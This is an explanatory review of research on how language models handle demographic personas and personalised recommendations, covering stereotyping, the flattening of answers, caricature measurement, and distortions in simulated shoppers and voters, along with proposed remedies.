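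Evidence from the people receiving tailored advice is scarce and mixed. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) compared 345,000 answers that six models gave with and without being told the user was autistic, then interviewed autistic people about such advice. The interviewees found it supportive in some contexts and infantilising or stereotyped in others. Even members of the same group can disagree about whether a model should use the same fact.

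### What a customer never sees

If a model gives four places in a list of ten products to hair and skin products because the customer is Black, it leaves out four other products, perhaps headphones or a smartwatch. Each suggestion may be reasonable on its own, but the customer is less likely to find products that the model doesn't associate with that group.

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that less variety can help in highly personalised recommendations but harm users who need to explore. For example, a customer replacing an empty bottle of conditioner wants a short, predictable list, while someone looking for a first hobby or a gift needs a more varied one.

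Identity is only one cause of narrow recommendation lists. In the restaurant study, the average model never recommended 41.5% of the available places to any of the 320 users. All five models omitted 18.8% of the places, compared with the 2.0% expected if their omissions had been independent. A second assistant would therefore often omit the same places as the first. A shop that removed gender from its prompts might find the lists more equal but still very narrow, so it should measure variety separately from equality, both for each group and for customers overall.

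### Consent and disclosure

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries how acceptable they found different ways of personalising a chatbot. They rated methods based on preferences they had stated or ratings they had given as more acceptable (74.2 out of 100) than methods that inferred preferences from other information, including demographics and chat history (52.5).

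The same people also tried four chatbots without knowing which was which. They picked the first reply from the chatbot prompted with their demographics or a profile as the best 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the ordinary version of the model. The prompted chatbot gave shorter replies, which explains much of its disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues did not test shopping advice, but their results give no reason to assume that customers will be happier with a chatbot that is given their demographics.

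Consent could be specific to the product. A customer might let a shop use her gender for clothes sizes but not for power tools, or let it use her skin tone for make-up without telling it her race. Kantharuban and colleagues criticise chat memory that is on by default, because users have to search through it themselves to decide which facts about their identity the system keeps.

Telling customers which profile facts affected their recommendations would let them correct a poor assumption, provided the app doesn't rely on the model's own explanation. The app can record which facts it added to a prompt, run the request again without them and show which products changed. A customer who sees that cordless drills were left out because of her stated gender can ask for them back. This is harder when the hint comes from dialect or a passing remark, since the app can't delete it without rewriting the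 request. Even a customer who agrees to let the model use her ancestry still gets bad advice if the model is wrong about people who share it.

Studies of current shopping assistants do little to help customers decide whether to agree. As *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out, most research on AI product recommendations sends researchers' own questions directly to the models rather than through the apps that consumers use. Such tests can show what a model does with a stated race or gender, but not how often an app adds one to a customer's question.

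## Tests of whether persona prompts caricature and flatten groups

A model's choice from a list of products reveals little about how it represents the person choosing. Longer answers reveal more, so several researchers have asked models to write as members of particular groups and compared the answers with what people write.

### Speaking as a member or as an outsider

*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would, for example a White person answering as a Black person. The models, which included GPT-4 and are now old, gave 100 answers to each question for each identity.

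Wang and colleagues tested whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, based on shared words, embeddings and a sorting of the answers into five categories. The table shows how many comparisons put a model significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Persona | What life is like for the group | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
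| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Nonbinary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The six measures describe the same answers, so 18 of 24 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The counts also don't show how often a model was significantly closer to the members.

In one example of this problem, GPT-4 was answering as a person with impaired vision. Asked about immigration, it said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border, which turned a question about immigration into one about eyesight. If a bank asked the same persona about a savings account, the answer might likewise be mostly about screen readers.

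The pattern did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive. Choosing a kettle may be more like that task than like describing one's life, so the study doesn't show that simulated shoppers make the choices outsiders would expect of them.

The evidence for flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than real members of the groups they portrayed on nearly every measure. Across 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. When prompted to answer as nonbinary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while real participants pointed out that not all nonbinary people use the same pronouns.

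Later work found the same lack of variety. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that digital twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes in one large set of studies. It also cites evidence that synthetic survey data can reverse a relationship, so that an attribute associated with warmer feelings among people is associated with cooler feelings in the simulation. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's word associations were too similar within each group and, in a further analysis, that the model had made up sharply separated group stereotypes.

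Wang and colleagues also tried some remedies. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though not for Black men on Llama 2. Names helped less for White personas. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4 write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Some teams only want a wide range of ideas and don't need those ideas to represent a population. The researchers found that personas built from hobbies, everyday details or even star signs produced at least as much variety as those built from race or gender. A designer brainstorming about kettles can therefore leave out demographic attributes without losing variety.

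### A test for caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that is both recognisably different from a neutral one and exaggerated, so variety alone doesn't show whether an answer is a caricature. An exaggerated answer emphasises the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic. Difference alone is not a fault, since people in different groups may really have different things to say.

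Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate 100 comments by the persona on the topic, 100 by an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and 100 by the persona with no topic given.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance on new comments, there is no caricature.
3. Find the words that distinguish the comments with no topic from those with no persona. Average the embeddings of the persona words and of the topic words, and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is a direction that runs from the topic to the persona.
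4. Measure how closely each set of comments points in that direction, using cosine similarity, and rescale the result:

exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the similarity for the persona's comments on the topic, s_topic for comments on the topic without a persona, and s_persona for the persona's comments without a topic. Suppose these are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5 for a persona discussing kettles. The score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the comments are halfway between ordinary remarks about kettles and general remarks about being that sort of person.

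Cheng and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was greatest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and least for men and women. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, so a question about a particular kettle should produce less than a question about kitchen products in general.

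The procedure needs no human answers, so a company can use it before running a survey. But without those answers, it can't show whether real members of a group talk as the model does. It can also miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic given, one post praised her new vacuum cleaner. The simulated women's posts contained various gender stereotypes but had low exaggeration scores, because the score only detects a shift from the topic towards the persona. A simulated woman who discusses vacuum cleaners sensibly would pass, even if the model had wrongly assumed that she wanted one.

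### What else changes along with a price or an income

Some distortions come from facts that the prompt doesn't mention. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini about 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. They also asked 991 people whether they would buy the products at randomly chosen prices.

When the researchers raised a product's price in the prompt, the model also assumed a higher price for a competing product, a higher price on the customer's last visit and a later expiry date. As the price rose, fewer real people bought the product, but purchases by simulated customers first rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded.

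An example with a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, which normally cost $8.26, shows how such assumptions can hide the effect of a price rise. Suppose 60% of customers buy it when a rival cola costs the same, and the share falls by 10 percentage points for every dollar that Coca-Cola costs more. The rival prices are also invented:

| | Coca-Cola | Rival cola | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal price | $8.26 | $8.00 | 57% |
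| Price raised, real store | $11.56 | $8.00 | 24% |
| Price raised, simulation | $11.56 | $11.00 (assumed) | 54% |

In the real store, the company loses 33 points at the higher price. In the simulation it loses only three, because the model assumes that everything in the shop is more expensive. The model could give this wrong answer even if it perfectly predicted how people compare prices.

Income causes a similar problem. If a prompt changes a persona's income from $40,000 to $150,000, the model's answers may also reflect a larger home, more education and a different city. Real people with high incomes do differ in these ways, so the extra changes are appropriate when estimating how richer and poorer customers differ, but not when estimating what the same family would buy after a pay rise. Gui and Toubia call a prompt ambiguous when it could stand for two questions with different correct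 answers, as this one could.

Stating more background facts in the prompt keeps the model from filling them in, but it also draws attention to them. When Gui and Toubia fixed the competitor's price at $8.26, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and never above it. Not all real customers notice the competitor's price, and some prefer one brand.

A longer test added facts about real people to the prompt in stages. With 14 demographic attributes, the predicted chance of purchase was off by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money cut the error to 0.097. But adding facts about patience, attitudes to risk, financial knowledge and the environment raised it to 0.203 with 25 attributes. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. They report only one order of adding the facts, so the result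 doesn't show which facts increased the error, but it is good evidence that a longer persona can make predictions less accurate.

They recommend telling the model that the price was set at random and over what range. This reduced errors by 1% to more than 60% in the models they tested. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour. This may account for some of the gain, since models are often better at estimating a group's answers than at answering as its members.

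### When a model writes the persona

The extra facts in that test came from people's own survey answers, but many companies have a model invent them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the results. The study began with 1,000 personas for each US state, each containing only facts such as age, sex and race, drawn from census data. A model then added more and more detail, from income and occupation to political views and hobbies, and finally wrote free-form descriptions.

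In simulations of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. The more of each persona the model had written, the more the simulated voters favoured the Democrats, who won every state when the model wrote the most. The same shift appeared for 2016 and 2020, and also when one model wrote the personas and another played them, so some of the bias must come from the text of the personas. Yi-34B leaned to the right instead.

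Product choices also shifted as models invented more of each persona's details. The personas increasingly preferred an expensive car with environmentally friendly features to a cheaper one without them, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could not tell which personas' choices were closer to those of real people. But a carmaker using the personas would reach different conclusions depending on how much of each one a model had written.

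The invented details were also unusually cheerful. The free descriptions often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. This is a particular concern for Personagram and FocusGen, which both use personas with invented details.

### Why answers narrow and gaps widen

Wang and colleagues trace the outsider's point of view to the text that models learn from. Authors rarely state their race or eyesight unless it is relevant, so text that mentions an identity is often written about the group rather than by its members. This would explain why White personas also sounded like outsiders' imitations, since White Americans seldom remark on their own race. The improvement from using names also fits this explanation, because names often appear beside an author's own words. But the evidence is indirect, since the researchers did not train models on different text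 and compare them.

Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They argue that training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text and so removes variety. But the usual training score, cross-entropy, rewards a model for matching the real proportions. If 60% of authors write "yes" and 40% "no", a model that gives "yes" a probability of p has an average loss of

−0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

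This is 0.67 when p is 0.6 and 1.85 when p is 0.99, and lower is better. A model that always predicts the majority answer is heavily penalised, so something else must account for most of the narrowing.

The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is a better candidate. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose answers at random in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured the error with total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to give the right proportions. In the OLMo 2 models, this error rose from 0.24 before the assistant training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its three stages. Extra training on code did not have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5.

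GPT-4o answered each opinion question 50 times per persona, and for 57% of persona-question pairs it gave the same answer every time. One likely reason, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), is that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer conventional ones, even when the alternatives are equally correct. The paper also reports that some tuned models produce too much variety, so this narrowing is common but not inevitable.

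The same training can widen the gaps between simulated groups. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models before and after this training, using 59 questions about economic issues from a US survey. Differences between simulated groups were about 70% as large as those between real groups before the training, and about twice as large afterwards.

Flattening and amplification may therefore share a cause, because a model that strongly favours one answer both removes variety within groups and widens the gap between them, as in the 60 and 40 per cent example. The evidence from these three models is limited because the largest had 32 billion parameters and most of the groups were political. Developers do not release their leading models in untuned form, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test on these models.

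A persona prompt that lists someone's politics lets the model use that information for every question, including those that real people answer with little regard to their politics. In the survey data that Chen and colleagues used, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes from their personas, the differences that the personas produced fell by about half. When they removed only the most influential attribute, the second-ranked one became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. Deleting a sensitive attribute may therefore just make the model rely on the next most influential one. People's answers to the 15 questions varied in nearly ten independent ways, compared with about five for the models, as if the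 models applied a few simple rules to every question.

### Restoring variety and reducing exaggeration

If a company needs only a group's overall answers, the most effective remedy so far is to ask the model directly for the percentages. Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 opinion questions against combining the answers of 100 personas. The direct estimates had a total variation distance of 0.22 from the real survey, compared with 0.46 for the personas, and needed one call per question instead of 100.

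When a team needs separate respondents, Jang and colleagues suggest changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls. This cut the error by 21% without extra calls. But the added variety comes from the model's sensitivity to order and wording, so it can bring the totals closer to a survey's without making any persona more like a particular customer.

A more representative set of personas also helps only in part. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method that weights generated personas so that their personalities resemble those of real people. It reduced the mismatch by about 32% compared with the best earlier set, but did not solve the problems of outsiders' views or flattening. *Persona Generators* (2026) instead has a model outline a varied population before filling in each person's details. This method aims to cover many possible views, which is useful for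 finding unusual objections but not for estimating how common each view is.

Combining different models can widen the range of opinions further. *More Is Not More* (2026) finds that models with different architectures produce largely separate sets of opinions. A team looking for possible complaints about a product could therefore use several models, though the wider range may not be more realistic.

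The effect of further training has depended on its purpose. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models and found that those most faithful to individual personas produced the most polarised populations. In the two cases it examined, training models specifically to play personas made their answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training can raise or lower the variety of answers towards a chosen target. Rewarding a model for staying in character may strengthen its stereotype of that character, while training it on a range of real answers gives it a range to match.

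Few of these remedies have been tested on products. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked models for explicit percentages, mainly for choices among 300 American airports, and used Amazon purchases as a cross-check. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026) had synthetic consumers judge visual marketing. Their answers varied too little in every set-up, even when the model, format, prompt or temperature changed.

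Gui and Toubia report the largest gain on products. They trained GPT-4o mini on people's answers about some types of supermarket goods and tested it on other types. The average error in the predicted chance of purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.134, and to 0.113 when the prompts also explained that prices were random. The method requires a survey of real customers, in this case nearly 1,000 of them. The test measured only average demand at each price, not differences between groups of buyers.

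Simulated answers need to be checked separately for each group, as Tigre and Souto show with an invented example in which a company launches a biodegradable cleaning product. Three models largely agree on which customer segments are most eager to buy it, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. But when the company compares the simulated answers with a survey of 200 real customers, only two of the segments pass.
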